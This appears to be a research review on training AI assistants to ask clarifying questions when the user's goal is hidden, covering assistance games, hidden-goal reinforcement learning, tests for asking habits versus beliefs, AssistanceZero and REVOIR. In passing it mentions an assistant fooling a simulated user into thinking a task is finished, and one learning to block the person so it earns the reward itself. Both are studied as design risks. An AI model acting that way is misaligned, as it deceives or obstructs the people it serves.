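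Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, all simple enough that they could compute the optimal behavior exactly. A two-armed bandit is a pair of slot machines with unknown payouts. Trying the less familiar machine may lose money now but can improve every later choice, much as asking a question gives up some reward now but improves the action that follows. The researchers trained the bandit networks with a policy-gradient algorithm, Impala, on episodes of 20 steps. After training, the networks collected almost the same reward as the optimal agent, and training runs with different starting points converged on the same behavior.

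Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memories with the optimal agent's belief by training a mapping from one to the other and checking whether the mapped states still produced the right outputs. The optimal agent reproduced the networks' behavior well, but the reverse mapping was less accurate, probably because the networks kept distinctions that a Bayesian would drop, such as the order in which heads and tails came up. On the bandit tasks, untrained networks' states often matched the optimal agent's about as well as trained networks' states did, so the match is weak evidence that training created a belief in those tasks. The match in behavior is much stronger evidence, though it comes from small networks and tiny tasks.

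### What "to optimum" and "over the training distribution" require

The result, as it is sometimes stated, is that a network with memory, trained to optimum over a distribution of tasks, is Bayes-optimal. This depends heavily on both the memory and the training to optimum over the task distribution.

Training "to optimum" first requires that some setting of the network's weights produces the optimal policy. The network must have enough memory to keep whatever past information matters for the next decision, and Mikulik and colleagues confirmed that networks with too little memory fell short. A language model can reread the whole conversation, so memory may be less of a problem than working out what the conversation implies. Training must also include enough episodes and find the best setting. Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that training finds it "a very strong assumption", since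 success depends on the network, the optimiser and the tasks. In the worst case, the number of histories that need different responses grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Policy gradients also can't reinforce asking unless the model already samples some questions.

The objective also has to be the reward alone. With RLHF's usual penalty for straying from the starting model, the optimum is different, and each action's probability is proportional to

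starting probability × exp(expected reward / penalty strength)

Suppose the starting model asks 1 percent of the time after the disk remark and otherwise deletes only the temporary files. Asking is worth 9 and deleting those files is worth 6.4. With a penalty strength of 1, the fully optimised model would ask only 12 percent of the time. A weaker penalty would bring it closer to always asking.

"Over the training distribution" means that the policy is best on average over the goals in the training program, weighted by how often the program draws them, with a user who behaves like the simulated one. A history that never occurred in training has no effect on the training reward, so a policy can be optimal whatever it does there. Ortega and colleagues note that what the network does on such inputs depends on how it generalises, especially when episodes run longer than in training. Some of the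 networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained on 20 steps still tracked the optimal agent over 30, but the optimality result does not guarantee this.

Bayes-optimality also has drawbacks, even when training achieves it. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) points out that a Bayes-optimal agent treats an unfamiliar situation as if it knew the probabilities, so it does not become more careful when a request is unlike anything it has met. It also considers only expected reward, so a chance of losing the only copy of a data file matters only as much as the training reward makes it matter. Grau-Moya and colleagues changed both traits by changing the training. For example, they made an agent sensitive to unfamiliar situations by letting it learn from the advice of several models, which tend to disagree when a situation is new. Plain hidden-goal training may therefore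 not be enough to produce an assistant that asks more in unfamiliar situations.

### Assistants that learned to ask without words

The bandit experiments include no person. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained assistants to play a simple assistance game with a partner. The two players moved around a small grid and collected objects of two kinds. Each object of the right kind earned both players 1 point, and each of the wrong kind lost them 1. Only the partner knew which kind was right. The assistant received no rewards during a game, so it could learn the goal only by watching and interacting with its partner. Woodward and colleagues trained both players together with recurrent Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly. The results therefore support the general idea of hidden-goal training but do not test policy gradients.

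In the first experiment, the pair averaged 4.6 points, compared with 4.0 for a partner trained to play alone and 4.9 when the assistant could also see the goal. An assistant without memory earned nothing. When the partner lost 0.4 points for each move it made, the pair scored 3.6, compared with 1.2 for the partner alone, and the assistant earned 3.2 of the pair's points. It had learned to infer the goal from one or two of the partner's moves, and sometimes from the partner's failure to move. In a second experiment, each player could see only one cell around itself. The assistant followed its partner until the partner made a move that revealed the goal, then went off to collect objects by itself.

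The third experiment produced something close to a question. The world was a short L-shaped corridor with one object. In half of the games the assistant could see the goal, so the partner could not tell whether the assistant needed help. When the assistant did not know the goal, it moved into the partner's view. The partner then moved until it could see the object, and took one more step toward the object only if the assistant should collect it. Nobody had programmed this exchange. However, only eight games were possible, and Woodward and colleagues used all eight for both training and testing. The assistant could also tell whether it knew the goal directly from its input, where the goal was either present or missing. The experiment shows that a shared reward can produce asking, but the assistant would have behaved the same way whether it held a belief about the goal or followed a simple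 rule about missing input.

Finally, ten people who did not know the research played a version with images, 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 without:

| Players | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained partner and assistant | 4.6 |
| Person and assistant | 4.2 |
| Person alone | 3.8 |

The assistant helped people, but it closed only about half of the gap between 3.8 and 4.6. Woodward and colleagues traced the shortfall to the 12 percent of games in which the assistant inferred the wrong goal. Without those games, people and assistants averaged 4.7, statistically the same as the trained pairs. The assistants cooperated well enough with people once they inferred the right goal, but they had learned to infer goals from partners who had trained alongside them. In the second experiment, trained pairs tended to open every game with a move in the same direction, but the direction differed between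 training runs, so a new partner could not know it. Training was also unreliable, with 64 percent of runs failing even under the more stable of the two methods the researchers tried on images.

A language model starts with an advantage here because it asks questions in a language people already share. It can still learn to rely on quirks in how its simulated user answers.

### The proposal for language models

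The first attempt to bring assistance into a large language model used imitation. *Assistance with large language models* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer clear trivia questions directly and ask about vague ones. Human labelers wrote a clarifying question for each of 611 vague questions, along with replies for the different things a user might have meant. During testing, a second copy of GPT-3 played the user. The assistant answered 16.1 percent of vague questions correctly, compared with 14.0 percent for a model that could not ask, and the two did about equally well on clear ones.

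The assistant seldom asked for clarification when a question was clear, but it failed to ask for 44.6 percent of the vague ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspected the training data, in which direct answers far outnumbered clarifying questions. When they balanced the two, the failures fell to 7.1 percent, but the assistant asked more needless questions and its accuracy dropped even on vague questions, to 13.1 percent. The mix of examples largely determined how often the model asked, and the researchers acknowledged that they would not know the right mix in real applications. That problem is the strongest practical argument for hidden-goal training, where the designer sets the rewards and the penalty for asking, and these determine the right amount of asking.

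Laidlaw and colleagues outlined how to train language models this way after pretraining. The user's and assistant's messages are the actions, and the state is the conversation so far. The hidden goal is a written task description taken from a large collection. A language model plays the user, either from a prompt that describes the task or after further training on real chats. When the conversation ends, another model reads the task description and judges whether the assistant completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of test cases that the finished code must pass.

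Each part removes an obstacle to asking that Laidlaw and colleagues see in RLHF. Scoring the whole conversation means that a question can raise the score by improving later responses. The hidden task is too complex to describe in one or two messages, so the assistant has something to ask about. The judge also knows the task, which reduces the reward for deception, because an assistant that fools the simulated user into thinking the job is finished still gets a low score. If the user cannot see some of the test cases, the assistant has a reason to look for bugs that she would miss.

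This was a sketch of future work that had not been tested on language models, and the paper's success in Minecraft had not come from PPO. The sketch also leaves open what penalty a question should carry. If the judge scores only whether the task is complete, questions don't lower the score, so an optimal policy may include any number of useless ones. The discount factor in the formal game could provide a penalty, since a discount of 0.9 per turn would reduce a reward of 10 to 9 when the assistant spends a turn asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead let the user set the penalties for reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong action.

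Others have since built similar training setups. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes one that extracts users' goals from a large collection of real chats and gives each goal to the simulated user and the judge, while the assistant sees only the conversation. Simulation makes such training practical because, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out, reinforcement learning needs far more conversations than people could reasonably supply.

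The model also learns what people are like from the simulated user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that assistant models prompted to play users tend to be cooperative and direct, unlike real people, who are often inconsistent. Suppose that a simulated programmer who wants the old data deleted says so in her first message 95 percent of the time, while a real one does so only half the time. If two thirds of users want only the temporary files deleted, a programmer who doesn't mention the old data in her first message would have a 2 percent chance of wanting it deleted too in training, but a 20 percent chance in real use. A question would be worth 0.15 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. If the penalty for asking is 1, a model trained perfectly on the simulated programmer would delete only the temporary files without asking, which would be a mistake with real programmers.

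## The case that training teaches a habit of asking

A model that earns the highest possible reward in hidden-goal training may still be following an asking habit instead of keeping track of what the programmer wants. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and the first author of *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, bases his main doubt about applying assistance games to deep learning on this possibility. His argument has four premises:

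1. Deep learning is a search over programs. Each setting of a network's weights is a different program, and training looks for one that scores well.
2. The program that training finds is what acts. To be safe in the way the theorems describe, that program must itself stay uncertain about what people want and reduce its uncertainty by observing them.
3. Training constrains only what the program does on the training inputs.
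4. Many programs behave the same way on those inputs. Some reason as an assistance game prescribes, and others do not.

Designers can train a model on an assistance game without getting a model that reasons about one. The problem is less serious for systems built around explicit planning or search, where designers can write a belief about what the human wants into the program. Shah says he would be excited about assistance games if AI seemed to be advancing toward such systems.

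The fourth premise establishes that other programs exist, but not that training produces them. On its own, the argument is a reason to be unsure what a model has learned. Concluding that it has learned a habit of asking also requires a reason to expect training to favor habits. One possible reason is how the model behaves before reinforcement learning begins. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) sampled 30 continuations for each of a set of factual questions from small models that had not gone through RLHF, and counted phrases such as "not sure". Japanese models trained on Wikipedia used such phrases in at most 0.7 percent of continuations, whether the question was about something familiar or something impossible, such as a time machine. The paper attributes this to how rarely encyclopedias hedge. There were only five Japanese questions of each kind, and none was a request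 with a hidden goal. Still, if a model's early questions follow the style of its training text, those are the questions that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

Shah thinks well of assistance games as a framework and considers most other objections to them weak, including several about deference and the complaint that a rule for learning the right goal only restates the problem of specifying it. His two further reservations are that a slightly wrong model of how people's behavior reveals their goals might lead to a badly wrong goal, and that researchers lack good techniques for handling explicit probabilities over very complex goals. Laidlaw and colleagues have since trained a network to predict such probabilities in Minecraft.

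Commenting on AXRP's interview with Hadfield-Menell, Shah wrote that for large neural networks, assistance games are more useful for analyzing how a system should behave in deployment than for guiding its training. Most training data doesn't involve a person the system can learn from, as deployment does. Hidden-goal training partly addresses this by adding a simulated user, but it does not address the four premises, which apply whether the user is real or simulated.

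### Three policies with almost the same reward

At least three kinds of policy could do well in hidden-goal training. A belief policy estimates what the programmer wants and asks when the answer is worth more than the penalty for asking. The other two are habits of asking. A wording policy asks when a request sounds vague, and a one-question policy asks once in every conversation and then acts.

Suppose the folder assistant trains on 1,000 requests. In 950 of them the programmer writes "clean up the project folder", and there is a 60 percent chance that she wants the old data deleted along with the temporary files. In the other 50 she writes "delete the caches, keep all data". With the rewards used earlier and a penalty of 1 for asking a question, asking after the vague request earns 9, while the best guess earns 6.4 on average. After the clear request, acting immediately earns 10 and asking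 first earns 9.

After training, the assistant receives two new kinds of request. In one, the programmer again writes "clean up the project folder", but the folder contains a note to keep all data. In the other, she writes "remove all generated files". Last year's runs generated the old data too, so although this request sounds precise, there is still a 60 percent chance that she wants that data deleted.

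| Requests | Belief policy | Wording policy | One-question policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, average reward | 9.05 | 9.05 | 9.00 |
| Vague request, but a note settles it | acts, 10 | asks, 9 | asks, 9 |
| Precise-sounding request that leaves the goal open | asks, 9 | acts, 6.4 | asks, 9 |
| Average of the two new kinds | 9.5 | 7.7 | 9.0 |

The wording policy ties for the highest score in training but has the lowest score afterwards. Its score of 6.4 assumes that it interprets "all generated files" cautiously and deletes only the temporary files. If it took the phrase literally, it would average −14 on those requests and −2.5 over both new kinds of request.

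The belief policy and the wording policy take the same action in every training conversation, so further training on these requests would not favor either one. Training does discourage the one-question policy, but only in the 5 percent of conversations where the request is clear, and only if asking is penalized. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in tests of models on a block-building game. In a pilot where questions carried no penalty, the models asked about almost every incomplete instruction, so the researchers could not tell whether the models were uncertain or were following a policy of always asking.

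### When a habit loses reward

The natural reply to Shah is that a simple substitute for a belief should lose reward once the training goals and situations are varied enough. In the folder example, suppose that 50 of the 1,000 training requests were vague but settled by a note, and another 50 sounded precise but left the goal open. The wording policy would lose 1 on each vague request and 2.6 on each precise-sounding one, an average of 0.18 per conversation. That difference in reward would favor the belief policy in training.

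Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a general version of this reply. His agents bet on whether an event will follow a series of actions, using what they remember of the past. Suppose the event has an 80 percent chance after one history and a 20 percent chance after another, but the agent's memory is the same after both. The agent must then bet the same way both times, so it wins half the time on average when it could have won 80 percent of the time, a loss of 37.5 percent of the achievable success. If such pairs make up a tenth of the cases, the agent's average loss is at least 3.75 percent, and any agent that loses less must distinguish at least some of those histories. The proof also covers agents that are not optimal and agents that choose actions with some randomness, as language models do.

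Earlier work had proved something similar for agents that can see the whole state of their world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with incomplete information. It also gives a limiting case in which every state looks the same to the agent. The agent's best policy then does not depend on how the states change, so nobody could recover a model of those changes from its behavior. Likewise, a hidden difference between goals can guide when an assistant asks only if it affects something the assistant can observe.

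The reply works for a distinction only if training tests it often enough and with enough at stake. Nayebi notes that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish cases that its goals never test. He also excludes evaluations in which one answer is almost always right, because an agent that always gives that answer would do well without representing anything. The original folder training set comes close to this, since asking is right 95 percent of the time.

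Even where the theorem applies, it requires the agent to distinguish between the two histories but doesn't specify how. A language model's input already differs between them, and reward can only make its actions differ too. A long enough list of cues could be sufficient: vague wording means ask, unless a note mentions keeping data, unless the note is about another folder, and so on. As training becomes more varied, the list has to become longer and more accurate, which makes estimating the goal look like the simpler solution. But a list and an estimate that lead to the same actions throughout training can still lead to different actions on a request unlike any in training, which is the case Shah is worried about.

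How much variety is enough has to be found by experiment. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to solve regression problems from examples in their input. Networks trained on up to about 64 different problems behaved as if every new problem were one they had already seen, while networks trained on many more could solve new problems. For one set of small networks, the change came at roughly 2,900 training problems, and training four times as long did not move it much.

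However, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes both kinds of solution as Bayesian, so the networks trained on few problems were not using a surface habit. One solution has a prior that covers only the training tasks, and the other has a prior that covers the wider set they came from. Low variety in training can therefore cause a failure other than an asking habit. A folder assistant might update its beliefs perfectly but consider only the goals of its simulated users, and so never ask a real programmer who wanted something else.

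### Tests that separate the policies

The three policies can earn nearly the same reward in training, so telling them apart requires changing one thing at a time in situations training did not cover.

| Change | Belief policy | Wording policy | One-question policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the answer in the context but keep the wording | Stops asking | Still asks | Still asks |
| Reword the request without changing what the assistant knows | Asks as often as before | Asks more if the new wording is vaguer, less if it is more precise | Still asks |
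| Raise the cost of asking, or the damage from a wrong guess | Asks less when asking costs more, and more when errors do more damage | No change | No change |
| Make the answers unreliable | Asks less once it has evidence of this | No change | No change |
| Make the ambiguity irrelevant to the action | Does not ask | Still asks | Still asks |

No single row identifies all three. Rewording identifies the wording policy but does not distinguish a belief from a fixed number of questions, and the other rows do not distinguish the two habits from each other. A real model may combine a belief with a reaction to wording. Then the size of each effect matters more than whether the model passes. Researchers should keep the test cases out of training, because a model trained on them could learn them as further cues.

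**Changing what the assistant knows.** PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents that appears in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, has two kinds of question that suit this test. Some look incomplete but are settled by earlier turns, while others look precise but are ambiguous because of details in the documents. Adding a note could discourage questions whatever the note says, so a careful version of the folder test would compare the note about keeping data with an equally long but irrelevant one, such as a note about who last edited the build script.

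Bila and colleagues varied the speaker while keeping the kind of wording the same. Both speakers sometimes leave out the color or number of blocks. One does so only when the builder can safely assume that the missing detail matches the previous structure. With the other, that assumption is wrong in 8 of 12 incomplete instructions. The builder sees the intended structure after each attempt, so it can learn which speaker is reliable. A correct structure gains 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5. If the usual assumption is right with probability p, guessing yields an average of 20p − 10 points and asking yields 5, so asking is better only when p is below 75 percent. A builder that already knew both speakers would never question the reliable one and always question the other, scoring 180 points over the 24 incomplete instructions. Always asking would score 120, and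 never asking would score 80. The models' confidence ratings reflected the unreliable speaker, but the models did not adjust their questions efficiently.

Rewording a request can test whether a model asks out of habit or because it is uncertain about the goal, but only if the new wording leaves the model's probabilities for the two readings of the request unchanged. Wording is evidence about the goal. A programmer who writes "clean up" when she could have written "delete the caches" may want more deleted, so a model that asks based on its beliefs could reasonably respond to the change. One way to check the probabilities is to have the model state them, though what it states may differ from what guides its actions. Comparisons of models' questions with such estimates have given mixed results. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that three models asked more when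 their stated beliefs were more spread out, while *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that some Qwen models' questions had little to do with their uncertainty.

*LHAW* (2026) varied how disruptive a question would be by describing the user either as a supervisor or as a busy executive, whom the model should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. A model might ask the executive fewer questions simply because the prompt discourages them. The effect of the remaining questions is more informative, since each one improved the work more. A model could also have separate habits of asking when wording is vague and staying quiet when users are busy. A belief policy implies, more specifically, that disruption and stakes should affect whether the assistant asks only when it is unsure of something that affects what it should do.

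Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, tested this kind of prediction on people. Participants played, for example, a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. Being unsure what kind of drink the customer wanted made them ask for clarification more often when the list was long, but made no clear difference when it was short, since they could just name everything. In a second experiment, a friend asked for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Across this and similar scenarios, going from one option to two raised people's ratings of asking by about 20 points out of 100, and going from two to three raised them by almost nothing. A model whose asking levels off in the same way is not necessarily following a habit, because a question already worth asking with two cabinets is still worth asking with three.

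Testing an assistant with several penalties would reveal more about its beliefs than testing it with one high and one low penalty. Nayebi proves that an agent's choices on simple bets show only which outcome it considers more likely, but that comparing the same bet with several known odds can recover the probability itself. In the folder example, a question is worth 6 times the probability that she wants the old data gone, unless the assistant is almost sure that she does. An assistant that stops asking when the penalty rises above 3.6 is therefore acting on a probability of 60 percent, and one that stops at 1.2 is acting on 20 percent. This works only if the model has learned to take the penalty into account. A model trained with one fixed penalty might use its belief to decide whether to ask but always apply the same cutoff, so it would fail the cost test even though it is neither a wording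 policy nor a one-question policy.

**Making the answers unreliable.** *CAPTURE* (2026) gives a rule for a simple choice in which both mistakes are equally bad. An assistant should ask when its own chance of error is greater than the chance that the answer is wrong plus the burden of asking, measured as a fraction of the harm from a mistake. If a question is a tenth as bad as a mistake and one answer in five is wrong, the assistant should ask only when its own chance of error is above 30 percent. In the folder example, one mistake is far worse than the other, so the assistant can tolerate fewer wrong answers. With a 60 percent chance that she wants the old data gone and a penalty of 1, asking stops being worthwhile once about 9 percent of her answers are wrong.

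An assistant that cannot learn that a user's answers are unreliable will keep asking, even if it has a perfect belief policy. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their planner with inattentive users who gave dismissive replies, such as "just go with your best guess", to 20 percent of questions, and to as many as 90 percent in further tests. They deliberately left this behavior out of the planner's model of the user, so the tests measure whether the planner still performs well when that model is wrong. A test of uncertainty tracking would first show the assistant that the user gives poor answers and then measure whether it asks less.

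**Making the ambiguity irrelevant.** The programmer could move the old data to another disk before asking the assistant to clean up the folder. The assistant would still not know whether she wanted that data deleted, but it should now delete the same files either way, so it would gain nothing by asking. This test also detects assistants that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. They have a belief about what she wants but ignore whether her answer would change what they do. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this approach as brittle because the level needs tuning for each task.

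People seem to distinguish vague language from uncertainty that matters. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found no strong link between ambiguous language and the questions people asked in a block-building task. Most of their questions were about what to build, such as "both sides or just this one?"

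## The case for modelling uncertainty separately from the policy

Some researchers accept that the best policy in hidden-goal training asks whenever asking is worthwhile, but doubt that policy gradient will find it. They propose using one component to estimate what the person wants and a separate calculation to choose an action based on that estimate. Laidlaw and colleagues built such a system for Minecraft, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built one for language models. Two obstacles to learning motivate the approach, and both appear in the folder example.

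### A question is worth nothing until the policy uses the answer

In the earlier example, deleting a batch of old files is worth +10 to the programmer with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Deleting without asking is worth 1 on average, and asking and then doing what she says is worth 7, minus a penalty for asking. But early in training the assistant may ask and then delete the files whatever she replies. That is worth 1 minus the penalty, which is less than deleting without asking, so training lowers the probability of asking. The earlier calculations in which training favored asking all assumed that the assistant already acted on the answer.

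Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the same holds for any policy whose actions don't depend on the answer, because the assistant's beliefs after each possible answer average out to its current belief.

So the assistant has to learn both to ask and to heed the answer, and neither pays without the other. Suppose it heeds a share q of the answers it gets, and a question costs 1. Asking is then worth 6q, which exceeds 1 only when q is above one sixth. Until then training discourages asking, yet the assistant can only learn to heed answers in conversations where it asks. A toy policy with two adjustable numbers, the log-odds of asking and the log-odds of heeding, shows how this can go wrong. It starts by asking in 10 percent of conversations and follows the exact policy gradient, with the same learning rate for both numbers:

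| Share of answers heeded at the start | Lowest rate of asking before it recovers |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 3% |
| 2% | about 1 in 2,300 conversations |
| 1% | about 1 in 6 million conversations |

Training with the exact gradient always recovers eventually. Real training estimates the gradient from sampled conversations, and at the lowest of these rates it might never sample a question. Designers can slow the collapse with an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out, though this also keeps the policy trying useless actions.

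### A reward that depends on an unseen goal is noisy

Deleting the files without asking gives a reward of either 10 or −20, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of nearly 14. The assistant would need about 750 attempts before its average reward was two standard errors above 0, the value of doing nothing. If it could see the goal, it would learn both rewards from a single attempt under each goal.

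Longer tasks add more noise because the reward that follows an action also depends on everything that happens afterwards. In an assistance game, that reward also includes what the person gains or loses by her own actions, which the assistant influences only indirectly. Laidlaw and colleagues believe PPO failed in Minecraft because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on the prediction at the same time, from the same noisy signal.

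### What PPO learned in Minecraft

The game takes place on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The person sees a blueprint of a house and the assistant does not. Either player can do nothing, move, place a block or break one, which makes more than 20,000 possible actions, though few are valid at any moment. A correct placement or removal earns both players 1 point, and an incorrect one loses them 1 point. People built the houses in an earlier study, and the test houses do not appear in training. The game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

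The assistant's actions don't include sending messages, so it cannot ask anything in words. It can learn about the house only by watching the person build and noticing when she undoes its work. The experiment therefore tests how an assistant learns to act under uncertainty about a goal, which asking requires, but it does not test asking itself.

For training, a network that imitated recorded human players took the person's part. The results below are averages over 1,000 test games with that simulated person:

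| Assistant | House completed | Person's place and break actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, search switched off in testing | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Early in training, most of the blocks that the PPO assistant placed or broke were wrong, so it mainly learned that building loses points and settled on building little or nothing. The best variant had no memory, received an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block, and earned reward only for its own actions. With that last change, it was no longer playing an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

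They tried 21 combinations of settings. When they also trained the best variant to predict the house, its share fell from 7.2 to 2.8 percent. This result bears directly on the argument for a separate belief, because training the policy network to predict the goal did not teach it to use the prediction.

### How AssistanceZero separates the two jobs

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the algorithm that reached superhuman play in Go and chess. AlphaZero looks ahead by simulating moves, for which it needs to know the rewards and what happens next. In an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal, so AssistanceZero learns to predict them. A single network with memory reads the history of the game and has four outputs, called heads:

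- the policy head gives a probability for each action of the assistant
- the value head estimates the total future reward
- the goal head gives, for every cell, the probability of each block type in the finished house
- the human-action head predicts what the person will do next

The assistant uses these heads in a tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one branch at a time:

1. From the current history, the search picks the assistant's action with the highest score. The score is the average result of that action so far plus a bonus, which is larger for actions that the policy head favors and the search has rarely tried.
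2. It draws the person's response from the human-action head and works out the new state of the grid.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's probabilities.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, runs the network on that history, and uses the value head's estimate to update the averages along the branch.

After 100 such passes during training, the assistant picks an action at random, and is more likely to pick those the search tried more often.

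Step 3 removes much of the noise. Suppose the goal head gives an 80 percent chance that a cell should hold a stone block and a 20 percent chance that it should be empty. The search values placing stone there at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, whereas PPO would receive +1 or −1 and have to average over many games. The goal head also removes the first obstacle, because it learns from the true house at every step, whatever the assistant does with the prediction. In the folder example, such a head would learn what "keep last year's runs" implies even while the policy ignored the programmer's replies. A search could then include the better action that a reply makes possible in the value of asking the question.

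Training minimises five terms, averaged over the steps of the recorded games:

loss = w₁ × KL(search's action probabilities, policy head)
+ w₂ × (value head − actual future reward)²
− w₃ × log P(true goal | history)
+ w₄ × KL(goal head now, goal head when the game was played)
− w₅ × log P(person's actual action | history)

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the w's are fixed or scheduled weights. The first term makes the policy head imitate the search. The fourth is included because the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. Without that term, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25.2 to 18.1 percent in a smaller test. Removing memory cut AssistanceZero's share to about zero but slightly improved PPO's performance, which suggests that only AssistanceZero was using the history to work out the goal.

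Switching off the search in testing made no difference, so a plain policy, which reads the history and picks an action, can have the skill once it has been trained with search. For language models, this means that the Minecraft result is evidence against one way of training a network, but little evidence of a limit on what a trained network can represent.

The comparison also changes more than one thing at once. AssistanceZero used search and a learned prediction of the person's actions. PPO had neither, although some variants got extra training signals computed from the true house. A fairer test of policy gradient would also show the hidden goal to PPO's baseline network during training, to reduce the noise. Laidlaw and colleagues did not include this variation.

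### The assistant with real people

An assistant that infers a person's goal from their behavior needs a good model of that behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people and found that those trained only to build efficiently were bad at predicting human actions and produced the worst assistants. The best ones combined imitation of human players with some planning. One of these finished 91 percent of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95 percent for real players. The researchers used it to train the assistant for their human study.

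Sixteen participants each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with an expert human assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an assistant fine-tuned to imitate the expert. The study did not include a PPO assistant. Participants did not know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale, they rated the expert's helpfulness at 4.0 on average, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the imitator's at 1.7. They needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the other wrong ones itself.

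### Computing the value of a question at run time

Tree search over block placements does not carry over easily to conversation, where both the goals and the possible messages are sentences. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published a method for language in September 2026, which they call REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning). It trains nothing. An ordinary language model supplies the ingredients, and a fixed rule combines them. In its version for answering ambiguous questions, each turn goes as follows:

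1. The model lists up to five readings of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, serve as the belief.
2. It drafts an answer and scores the draft against every reading. The weighted average is the value of acting now.
3. It proposes five questions. For each question and each reading, it simulates the user's reply, revises the belief, drafts a new answer and scores that.
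4. The rule subtracts the burden of reading the question and writing the reply, and selects the best question only if it is still worth more than acting now.

If users can correct the assistant after it acts, the value of acting also includes the chance to try again.

One of the two tests, ADAPT, is a simulated kitchen where the assistant makes breakfast for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of preferences satisfied. All the methods below used Llama-3.1-70B, and each range covers users whose profiles were available beforehand and users who were new:

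| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28–29% | 0 |
| ReAct (a short written thought before each action) | 36–37% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO (fine-tuned to ask) | 43–44% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always ask | 51–52% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, no example users | 50–52% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, with example users | 56–59% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Model that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

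REVOIR beat the fine-tuned model, Reflection-DPO, by 13 to 15 points while asking about a fifth as many questions. Reflection-DPO learned through preference optimisation from a teacher that knew the right answer, so the gap is evidence against that training method. It doesn't show how a model trained with policy gradients would have scored.

A correct rule for valuing questions was not enough without a good belief about the user's preferences. The scores in the table come from a version of REVOIR that kept a separate probability for each preference. When the belief ranged over complete user profiles instead, and the model had no example users, REVOIR satisfied 33 to 36 percent of preferences, no better than ReAct.

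### Reasoning effort and later corrections

The other test used ambiguous factual questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini as a ReAct agent at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked for very few clarifications. Its answers improved only slightly and unevenly, which suggests that the extra reasoning did not resolve the ambiguity. The researchers conclude that the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to consider whether asking a question would help. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The experiment did not include hidden-goal training, so it does not show what these models would do after it.

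Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often covered several readings of an ambiguous question instead of asking which was meant or guessing. When asked "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", it listed the actors from four versions. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers outscored every interactive method, including REVOIR, because the scoring did not penalise length. A longer answer that covers every reading can make a clarifying question unnecessary, as in the bartender experiment, where people named all the drinks when the list was short.

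The researchers also changed who ended the conversation. In one version the assistant's first answer was final, and in the other the simulated user could correct it. With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR asked fewer questions in the second version at every setting of its word budget, with a drop from 5.6 to 2.6 at the largest budget. The total number of questions and corrections fell at six of the seven settings and rose from 1.9 to 2.2 at the smallest. The total rose for every other method. ReAct went from 3.8 questions to 4.5, even though it was told in its prompt that corrections were coming and that it could commit to an answer sooner.

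That contrast holds for one small model. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking when corrections were possible, even with ordinary prompting, so some models can adjust without an explicit calculation. On the same small Llama model, REVOIR's advantage was also mainly that it asked fewer questions. At its smallest word budget, it scored 0.537 for correctness with 1.9 questions, while ReAct scored 0.541 with 3.8.

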